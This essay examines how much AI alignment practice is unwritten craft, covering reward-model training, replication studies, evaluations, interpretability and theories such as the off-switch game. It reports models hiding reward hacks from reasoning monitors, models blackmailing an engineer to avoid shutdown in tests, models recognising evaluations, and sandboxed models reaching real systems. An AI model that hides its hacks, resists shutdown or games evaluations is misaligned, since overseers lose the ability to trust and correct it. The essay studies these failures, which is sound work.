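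Interpretability researchers try to supply the explanation by studying what happens inside a trained network. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into meaningful components and describing how these components together produce a network's behaviour (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This has proved difficult, and the team has moved most of its effort to work that can be useful sooner. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, turning from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more immediate problems (Smith 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

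The two teams' change of priorities means that some of the best-equipped researchers in the field do not expect a full explanation soon. It does not prove that one is impossible, especially as both teams had pressing practical work to do. For now, a company that trains a network on its best workers can keep and copy much of what they do, but it has no manual that would teach the job to a new employee.

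Networks are nevertheless much easier to study than human experts. An interviewer has only the expert's testimony, whereas researchers can give a network the same problem thousands of times with one detail changed, record all its internal activity and alter any weight to see what happens. For example, they could cover the dark window in the photographs to find out whether the kiln program was relying on it. They cannot do the same with a potter's memory, so they may find it easier to partly explain a skill by studying the machine that learned it than by interviewing the person it learned from.

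## How much of AI alignment practice is unwritten craft

Copying a trained network does not transfer the know-how of the people who trained it. Some of that know-how is public, and companies keep other parts secret. Outsiders can easily mistake a secret for tacit skill because they lack the knowledge either way. Insiders can see the difference because a new employee with access to the files can read the secrets on the first day but may need months to acquire the skill.

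### The work step by step

Developers begin by training a language model on examples of good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early version of this at OpenAI. About 40 contractors wrote answers and ranked the model's own, and the paper reproduces much of the guidance they were given. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73 per cent of comparisons, so the guidance left a lot to individual judgement.

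Companies also publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's first paper on training with written principles, says the researchers chose those principles in a fairly ad hoc way. In *Claude's Character* (2024), Anthropic called adjusting a model's traits "a relatively hands-on process", in which researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

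In reward-based training, developers first need a way to score answers. One method trains a second network, the reward model, on people's comparisons. If r(x, y) is its score for answer y to question x, the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

so a lead of two points means that about 88 per cent of people should prefer the first answer. The developers then adjust the language model to raise the average of

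r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this training began. The second term penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. If β is too small, the model finds odd answers that the reward model overrates, and if it is too large, the model hardly changes. The formula is public, but it does not give the right value of β or say when to stop.

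Next, developers test the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of the mistake, says that the formal tests looked good but some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results. This is a rare documented case of testers sensing a problem that they could not pin down and that the measurements missed, though OpenAI did not report how often testers feel the same about models that turn out fine.

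Once a model is in use, other programs search records of its work for signs of misbehaviour, and people look into the alerts.

| Step | Largely published | Often secret | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Methods, and a few complete datasets | Most companies' data and how they mix it | Which examples are good |
| Writing principles | The principles of some companies | Details of how the text enters training | Which wording has the intended effect |
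| Reward-based training | Formulas and working code | Settings and graders for commercial models | How hard to push and when to stop |
| Evaluation | Results and many of the tests | Some tests and most transcripts | Whether an odd result matters |
| Monitoring | The general design | Exact instructions and thresholds | Which alerts to pursue |

AI companies write much more about testing than about training. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the section on model training starts on page 8 and ends by page 9, while the part on loss of control runs from page 63 to at least page 90. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers at AI companies read such reports to learn how their rivals handle alignment training and monitoring, but seldom find enough detail to copy the work. Cotra adds that competitors find it socially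 and legally difficult to share these details privately.

Much of this gap is secrecy. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let evaluators see internal evidence on how far AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. A company has no need to redact what nobody can put into words, so this suggests that a good part of its valuable knowledge is explicit. However, the redacted evidence was about the pace of research and may not have included alignment methods. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

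### Small choices that decided results

Reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind reward-based training, improves a program by trial and error. In the late 2010s, researchers who used it on simulated robots found that choices missing from their papers could determine their results. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained one program ten times with identical settings, changing only the random numbers at the start. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average scores were so far apart that a reader would have taken them for different methods. Different programmers' versions of the same method also gave very different scores.

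In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that small extras in the code accounted for most of the advantage that a method called PPO had over an older one called TRPO. PPO had overtaken TRPO, and OpenAI later used it to align language models. The official explanation for its success was a new formula that limits how far each update can change the program. The code also contained extras, such as rescaling the rewards, that the original paper barely mentioned or left out. Engstrom and colleagues measured their effect by switching them on and off in both methods.

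The extras resemble the laser's short lead, because people who copied working code got the benefit without knowing where it came from. Unlike the lead, they were already written down in code that anyone could read. Programmers have since catalogued them, and *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) goes through PPO's line by line. Some newer methods also have fewer parts to tune. Direct preference optimisation (2023), for example, learns from people's comparisons without a separate reward model or any trial and error.

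Missing details still mattered in 2025. That January the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training models to reason. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published algorithm to a base model DeepSeek used in one of its experiments. Their model scored 30 per cent on a mathematics competition, against DeepSeek's 47. *DAPO* (2025) describes the changes that closed the gap, including a different treatment of answers that exceed the length limit. With these changes, their model reached 50 per cent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's.

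Using DeepSeek's paper alone, ByteDance and Tsinghua fell 17 points short, and they made up the difference without visiting DeepSeek. The gap measures how much the paper left out, but not how much of that was tacit, because DeepSeek may have had every missing detail in unpublished code. ByteDance and Tsinghua released their own code and data, so the next team did not have to rediscover the changes.

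### A penalty that reached the wrong text

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. One such sign is reward hacking, or getting a high score through a shortcut, such as altering a test instead of fixing the program it checks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A model trained this way can avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

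The model mentioned its hacks less often. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's longer report, which come from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the hacks themselves increased by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grading process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, although the comparison covers only two runs.

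Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. The case is a better example of an unnoticed setting than of tacit skill. OpenAI researchers had reported the same effect in March 2025, after penalising a model's reasoning on purpose, so Google's staff could have read about it beforehand. They did not realise that their own penalty applied to the reasoning, much as physicists who knew the formula for inductance did not suspect the lead. An automatic check on what each grader can see would catch this mistake without relying on anyone's judgement.

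Other developers have made similar mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, covers two that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic had exposed models' reasoning to pressure from grading, and had trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour.

A setting can also go unnoticed during evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking exercises, built by an outside partner, that were supposed to run Claude models in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and in four cases they got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed and that staff came across in August while collecting material for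 METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

### Research taste and mentors

Researchers use "research taste" to mean judgement about which problem to work on, which experiment to run next and which result to distrust. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that a researcher may wait months or years to learn whether an idea was good. As a quicker source of feedback, he suggests that a newcomer list some ideas, ask a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10 and discuss the disagreements. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, compares acquiring taste to training a neural network, since a researcher makes a guess, sees how it turns out and adjusts.

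These accounts fit the idea of tacit knowledge well. A mentor who rates ideas gives verdicts, with or without reasons, like the potter who marks photographs of kilns as ready or not ready. But Olah and Nanda have both written guides to taste, so they evidently think some of it can be written down. Neither guide tests whether people with taste choose better projects than people without it.

The field trains many newcomers by apprenticeship. MATS, a programme for people entering AI safety research, places them with an experienced researcher for about three months, and Anthropic runs a similar fellowship. Many former participants now work at leading laboratories, but this is weak evidence that mentors pass on unwritten knowledge, because such programmes also select strong applicants, pay them, give them computing time and introduce them to employers. A fair test would give equally strong applicants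 the same money and computing time, but a reading list instead of a mentor.

### What outsiders have rebuilt

Alignment apparatus is easier to copy than a laser because most of it consists of files. A second team can run the same program on the same data, without having to guess at physical details such as where a capacitor goes. The results may still differ slightly, because computer chips do not always add numbers in the same order.

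Some developers publish their full recipes. *Tülu 3*, released by the Allen Institute for AI in November 2024, gives the data, code and settings for turning a base model into an assistant. In the institute's tests, the resulting models did better on average than the assistants Meta had made from the same base models. The report also covers methods that did not reliably help, which is close to what Collins wanted experimenters to publish about their failed attempts.

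Outsiders have also rebuilt methods whose inventors published less. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Shengyi Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's early work on training models to summarise posts and listed more than 20 details that mattered. Their two larger models beat the smaller one that OpenAI had released. They worked from OpenAI's published comparison data as well as its paper.

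These successes are strong evidence that a competent team can learn from documents and code how to make a model follow instructions. They provide less evidence about the hardest current work, which is keeping a model within its limits while it acts alone for hours on real computers. No company has published a comparable recipe for that.

### Rebuilding papers from their text

The closest equivalent to a laser-style replication test uses AI agents as the builders. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) gives an agent the text of a machine-learning paper and asks it to write code that reproduces the results without consulting the original code. It covers 20 papers from a 2024 conference, and OpenAI divided the work into 8,316 separately graded items with help from the papers' authors. In April 2025 the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 per cent. On a subset of three papers, the best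 attempts by researchers who had or were working towards doctorates scored 41 per cent after 48 hours, and OpenAI's o1 scored 27 per cent.

*CORE-Bench* (2024), from Princeton University, is easier in one way, because agents receive a paper's code and data and have to get the code running. The best agent at first completed 21 per cent of the hardest tasks. By December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95 per cent, after the organisers corrected grading errors, and they declared the benchmark solved. Today's agents run on models several generations newer, so both sets of scores are minimum figures for them. The two sets also come from different models, so we can't use them to measure how much harder it is to work from text than from code.

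Even a perfect score on PaperBench would not prove that a paper alone is enough to reproduce its results. OpenAI gave the agents notes clarifying each paper, which partly served the same purpose as the laser builders' telephone calls. The agents had also learned a good deal of other people's craft from huge amounts of public code, possibly including code for the same papers. A beginner with the same text might make no progress. Most importantly, the people who wrote the papers had already chosen the question, discarded the ideas that failed and decided what a good result would look like, and researchers say they need taste for those decisions.

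### How to measure the tacit share

Nobody has measured how much of alignment practice is tacit. An experiment could do it if a company opened its files to a number of equally capable teams. Each team would get the same base model, computing time and written description of how the finished model should behave, but different help:

- public papers only;
- the papers and all the company's internal documents, code and records;
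- the papers, the files and a month with the company's researchers;
- the papers, the files and a full written record of what those researchers told the teams they worked with.

If S stands for each group's average score, the share of the know-how that did not survive being written down is

(S_contact − S_record) / (S_contact − S_papers)

Suppose the teams with papers score 40, those with files 60, those with the written record 75 and those with personal contact 80. Half of the 40-point gap between papers and personal contact then comes from material that the company had in its files but left out of the papers, through secrecy or omission. Another 15 points come from relational knowledge, which the researchers could put into words but had not. The last 5 points, an eighth of the gap, are the best candidate for skill that writing cannot convey, though better writing might reduce them.

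The teams could be copies of one AI agent, which would make the groups equal and the experiment much cheaper. The answer would then hold for agents but might not hold for people, because agents have already read most of what is public. Whether the teams are people or agents, the experiment also needs a trustworthy score for how well a team has aligned its model.

### Whether anyone can recognise success

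It is easy to see that a laser works because it burns things. It is harder to see that a model is aligned, because a misaligned model that has learned to recognise tests may also behave well in them. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the companies' benchmarks. Sometimes the relevant test does not exist when a model is released. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for this came later.

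Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is unlikely. Its case that the models have no severe hidden misalignment rests on the company's experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, how the company trained the current models, and its tests of them. The report lists among the limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Craft enters the argument through the appeal to experience. Anthropic wrote its reasons down, but an outsider who has not worked with the earlier models has to take part of the judgement on trust.

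In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models' limited abilities, giving less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR (2026) had reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and its main disagreement then was also about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were.

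If an expert reviewer cannot tell whether the tests would detect a problem, good results are weak evidence of the developers' skill. This is close to the experimenter's regress. Careless work lowers the measured Q of sapphire, but a careless evaluator finds nothing wrong with a model, which looks the same as success. Failures are much easier to recognise. Nobody disputed, for example, that Claude had entered real companies' systems once Anthropic found the transcripts.

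Researchers can check evaluators independently by giving them a model with a known fault. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Such exercises can show that an evaluator has some skill before anyone relies on their verdict about a new model. They work only for faults that somebody has thought to plant, and faults that arise by accident in training may be harder to find.

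## Whether alignment skill survives a change in AI systems, and what theory could carry

An evaluator who can find planted faults in today's models may still miss faults in later ones. Future systems could become more capable than their overseers, so that nobody can tell good work from bad by looking at it. Developers may train them by methods that don't exist yet. AI systems may also design most of their successors, leaving people with little experience of how the new systems were made.

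How much of today's alignment skill would still apply to new AI systems depends on the kind of skill, and some of it is specific to one kind of system. A developer may know from experience how strong a penalty stops a particular language model from drifting too far during training, but that knowledge will be useless if later systems learn in some other way. Skill in experimenting is more general, because the habit of checking the set-up before announcing a surprising result is needed with any system. But people acquire this habit by making mistakes and noticing them, which becomes harder once a system's overseers can't tell that anything went wrong. Knowledge of why a method works should apply most widely, since researchers can use it to predict what will happen in untested conditions.

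### Theory before building

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think today's alignment practice will fail on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at everything. They and other MIRI staff expect human extinction if researchers build it with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods" (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). In an August 2026 debate (transcribed by gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), Yudkowsky called aligning such a system "beyond the reach of current human institutions". His opponent, Geoffrey Irving of the research organisation Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

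In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the reasoning behind this view and tries to answer it. On this view, a superintelligence might be able to take over as soon as it exists, so researchers could never safely experiment on it. They would have to understand it as thoroughly as rocket engineers understand rockets, because any part they did not understand could be fatal. They would also need to know what minds, values and intelligence are, and they may never learn this from experiments on current models.

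In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. Nearly everything researchers know about a model's behaviour comes from situations where it had no such option.

Carlsmith agrees that building a safe superintelligence will take deep understanding, but he asks how much of the knowledge behind rockets and nuclear reactors came from ideas that nobody could check by experiment or proof. Even Einstein's theory of relativity, a great conceptual advance, made predictions that physicists could test. This is a good answer to the claim that experiments cannot produce deep understanding. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, because rocket engineers learned a lot from rockets that blew up and then built another, while there might be no second attempt with a superintelligence.

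The pessimists' case therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems that fail without doing irreparable harm. Practice on weaker systems is very useful if stronger ones would fail for the same reasons, but if they would fail for new reasons, researchers can prepare only by developing a theory that predicts those reasons. Bensinger and colleagues call for an aggressive policy response to prevent the catastrophe, and MIRI does not propose rushing to develop such a theory while companies keep building AI systems.

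### Theory as a backup

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on people's comparisons and now heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives theory a more limited role. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. Developers could still apply workable methods badly, so the other 70 to 80 per cent of cases are not necessarily safe. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

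Christiano expects that if the methods failed, slowing development would gain months or years rather than decades, and people would spend much of that time on emergencies, so he wants a new approach ready beforehand. He also doubts that watching the old methods fail would suggest a better one. In his view, a model that hacks a company to earn a reward and a model that tries to overthrow a government differ mainly in how capable they are.

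Christiano expects future systems to be built much like today's. He still considers the guess he published in 2016 about what transformative AI would look like a good description of AI in 2026, and he thinks the changes from here to broadly superhuman AI will be smaller still. If he is right, a change of design will not make skill tied to neural networks obsolete, and the main danger to that skill is that the systems will become too capable for their overseers to supervise.

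### Learning from each generation

Many researchers at AI companies expect to adapt their methods as new models arrive. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) are encouraged by their results to think that their training techniques will keep working on future Claude models, and that other companies can use similar ones. Smith and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's interpretability team now judges its progress by experiments. A theorist who never tries an idea on a real system can spend years on it without finding out that it is wrong. Carlsmith similarly suggests that conceptual progress may matter less if it leads to no predictions.

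Neel Nanda, the team's leader, gives an example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's tests, but it had recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers discovered this by studying the model's internals. The example supports both sides, because a kind of test that had exposed misaligned behaviour in earlier models gave a falsely reassuring result on a newer one, but people with practical skill noticed. They were able to notice because they had another way of examining the model, which might itself stop working one day.

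People who work closely with current models can still worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

### What has carried over so far

At least one alignment method has survived a change in neural network design. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained small networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People compared pairs of short clips of the networks' behavior, and a reward model learned from their choices. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with the transformer design that later chatbots also used.

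The formula that turns people's choices into scores needed little change, but the researchers had to add a penalty to keep the model from drifting into unnatural text. Experience of judging robots' movements was presumably little help in judging paragraphs. Christiano worked on both papers, so we can't tell from this case whether the formula would have been enough for a team that had never used it. The case also involved only tasks that people could judge for themselves, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip.

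A method can fail just because people start using models differently. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations. This had worked while people mostly chatted with models, but it stopped working once models began to act on their own with software tools. In fictional tests, Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the old training didn't cover such situations, so the model relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

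The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios much like the tests. Misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (short pieces of text) reduced it to about 1 per cent.

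A much smaller set of 3 million tokens, in which users face moral dilemmas and the model only gives advice, worked just as well despite looking nothing like the tests. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour than models trained on imitations of the tests. Anthropic used such imitations to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reward-based training.

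So reasons carried over to new situations better than examples of good behaviour did. Kutasov and colleagues lack comparable knowledge of their own methods. They don't fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than conversations do, and they acknowledge that such gaps limit how well they can predict results in new settings. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how scale affects the methods.

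They also warn that undocumented details may turn out to matter for other companies. They did document that Claude drafted each answer in the advice examples and then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, misconduct was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. A team that heard only the general idea of training on ethical advice could have lost nearly all the benefit.

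Seven months later, Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who reported failures as well as successes. It suggests that researchers still learn mostly by trial whether training has carried over.

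Lindsey also says that skill at monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning is losing value. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who is very good at reading such transcripts could become less useful even if model architectures stay the same.

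### Handing the work to AI researchers

Carlsmith proposes building AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, and having it work out how to align more capable systems. If such AI systems arrive soon, he expects them to be fairly similar to current models. Human skill would then have to carry over only to the next few generations of models, and these AI systems would take the work further. Carlsmith wrote the essay while working for the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

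Developers need a way to judge research before they can train an AI to do it well. For some projects they can track a measurement, such as how often a model deceives its users. For others they can rely on experiments or proofs, as scientists usually do. But some alignment research, such as deciding whether an overall safety strategy makes sense, can be judged only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith calls this conceptual research and considers people's record of judging it fairly weak.

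The standards for conceptual research are largely unwritten, and experts do not share them. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano, and could not settle it even though both were honest. An instruction to match the best human experts therefore doesn't specify who decides which experts are best. Training on examples has the same problem. A program can learn to recognise a ready kiln from a potter's verdicts, but if two potters disagree, somebody has to choose whose verdicts to use. Alignment is also a young field, with few finished examples to learn from and few experts to judge new ones.

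An AI doing research could go wrong without any wish to deceive, by producing work that flatters its evaluators' opinions or leaves them with no idea what to think. People judge a colleague's research partly by what they know of the colleague, including whether he or she is honestly trying to get it right. They have much less of this kind of evidence about an AI.

Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first. AIs could then run many experiments on ways of helping people judge conceptual work, such as having two AIs debate a question or splitting it into smaller ones. He accepts that such methods may not be enough, since a crowd of untrained people probably could not assess a new result in string theory, even if the task were split into very small parts.

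Soares and Yudkowsky have a different objection. Carlsmith reports Soares's view that good researchers keep asking what they are trying to do and why. An AI that asked itself the same questions might conclude that it wanted something its developers had not intended. John Wentworth, another sceptic about automating alignment research, accepts that early AIs capable of transformative work won't be plotting against people, so his doubts must have a basis other than sabotage. Christiano worries that AIs may keep producing conceptual "slop" that does well only by short-term measures.

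The best evidence for automation comes from problems that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, devised training methods and tested them. They worked on ten failures, including deception and flattery, each with a public benchmark. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

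The agents did no better when they started from the humans' ideas, so on these tasks, what the researchers managed to write down added nothing. But other people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them, so this result doesn't show that the researchers' judgement is worthless. In its own summary, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls it "enormously challenging" to measure the success of alignment research.

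### What a theory would need

A theory could carry know-how to a new kind of AI system if it identified the variables that decide whether a method works, let researchers predict where the method stops working, and had been checked on existing systems. Without that check, researchers would first learn of a mistake when they relied on the theory.

Theories of idealised agents look promising for this purpose because they describe a system only by its beliefs and goals, and so might apply however anyone builds it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is a clear example. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0) or wait for the person to allow the action or switch it off. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is worth

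E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking, so it never loses by waiting.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and waiting is worth 2. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth

½ × 4(1 − q) + ½ × (−2)q = 2 − 3q

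which is less than 1 once q is above a third. A robot that pursues the person's interests would then do better to ignore the person. The model therefore identifies two variables, the robot's uncertainty and the person's error rate, and gives the exact point at which deference stops paying. This bears directly on systems that are more capable than their overseers.

But nobody knows how to find these variables in a language model. Its weights do not contain a readable list of possible values for U, and its training does not guarantee that U has any influence on what it does. So developers can't use the result to work out whether a particular model will let people switch it off.

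Other work on idealised agents has mainly shown where simple solutions fail. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues looked for goals that would make an agent accept being shut down without trying to prevent or cause it. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. This is a useful warning, but it gives developers no method to apply.

ARC starts from real networks instead. Its researchers want to explain from a network's internal workings why it does well on its training data, and then predict when it will stop doing so. Such an explanation might show, for example, that a model gives truthful answers only when it classifies its situation as training. The plan assumes that good explanations exist and that finding one is not much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the first assumption is very likely to be true and gives the second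 less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, but Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

If ARC succeeds, each new network will need its own explanation, possibly one too large for a person to read. The know-how that carries over will be the procedure for finding explanations.

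A project described in *piramid progress and plans* falls between these approaches. Its researchers prove results about simplified networks and then look for the same statistical patterns in realistic ones. They say the gap between theory and practice in interpretability is "currently large".

Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of Claude's blackmail is much less formal, but it comes closer to meeting the three conditions. It identifies a variable, how well safety training covers a situation, and predicts bad behavior where coverage is poor. The researchers could also test it. If the model was falling back on ideas about AI from ordinary text, it should behave worse when the AI in the scenario is not called Claude, and stories about better AIs should improve its behavior. Both predictions held. However, nobody has an exact measure of coverage, and the explanation would not apply to a system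 that had learned nothing from human writing.

| Theory | Variables | Predicts where a method fails | Testable on present systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser circuit formula | Capacitance and inductance | Partly; it gives the length of the pulse but not the longest that works | Yes |
| Off-switch game | The robot's uncertainty and the person's error rate | Yes, for the idealised robot | Not on language models, where nobody can measure the variables |
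| ARC's planned explanations | Found separately for each network | That is the aim | Yes, but without success so far |
| Theory of simplified networks | Statistics of features and errors | Only where real networks resemble the simplified ones | Partly |
| Kutasov and colleagues' explanation | How well safety training covers a situation | Roughly | Yes |

### Where the comparison with lasers and bombs breaks down

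The histories of lasers and nuclear weapons offer only analogies for this problem, and some are poor. The British laser builders were copying a device that already worked, whereas alignment researchers want to know whether their skill will apply to a system that nobody has built. They have no working example to visit.

The American hydrogen bomb is a closer comparison, because an experienced team had to develop a new kind of weapon. It took them seven years, despite what they had learned from the atomic bomb. This supports the view that skill with one generation of a technology may not be enough for the next. But the designers could fail and try again, as Livermore did, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a failure with a superintelligence to be final.

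Later bomb builders also knew that a bomb was possible. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence can be aligned, so alignment researchers are more like the Americans in 1942 than the countries that followed.

The end of nuclear testing seems to show the risk of relying on judgement that people can no longer check. During the moratorium of 1958, laboratory staff came to trust their calculations more, and alignment researchers might similarly come to trust tests that don't include any dangerous inputs. The comparison understates the difficulty of alignment in one way, because the physics of warheads stayed the same after testing stopped, so old results remained relevant, and a warhead could not recognise a test and behave differently. But alignment researchers can run thousands of cheap experiments on smaller models and repeat them on exact copies, which makes their position better in that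 respect than the comparison suggests.

The early days of Los Alamos may be the most useful parallel for anyone who hopes that theory alone will be enough. The physicists had the basic idea of the bomb in 1943, but the laboratory still grew to about 3,000 technical staff. A correct theory of alignment could leave a similar amount of practical work, although AI systems might do much of it. The older cases offer no parallel for that, since devices such as lasers did not help to design their successors.
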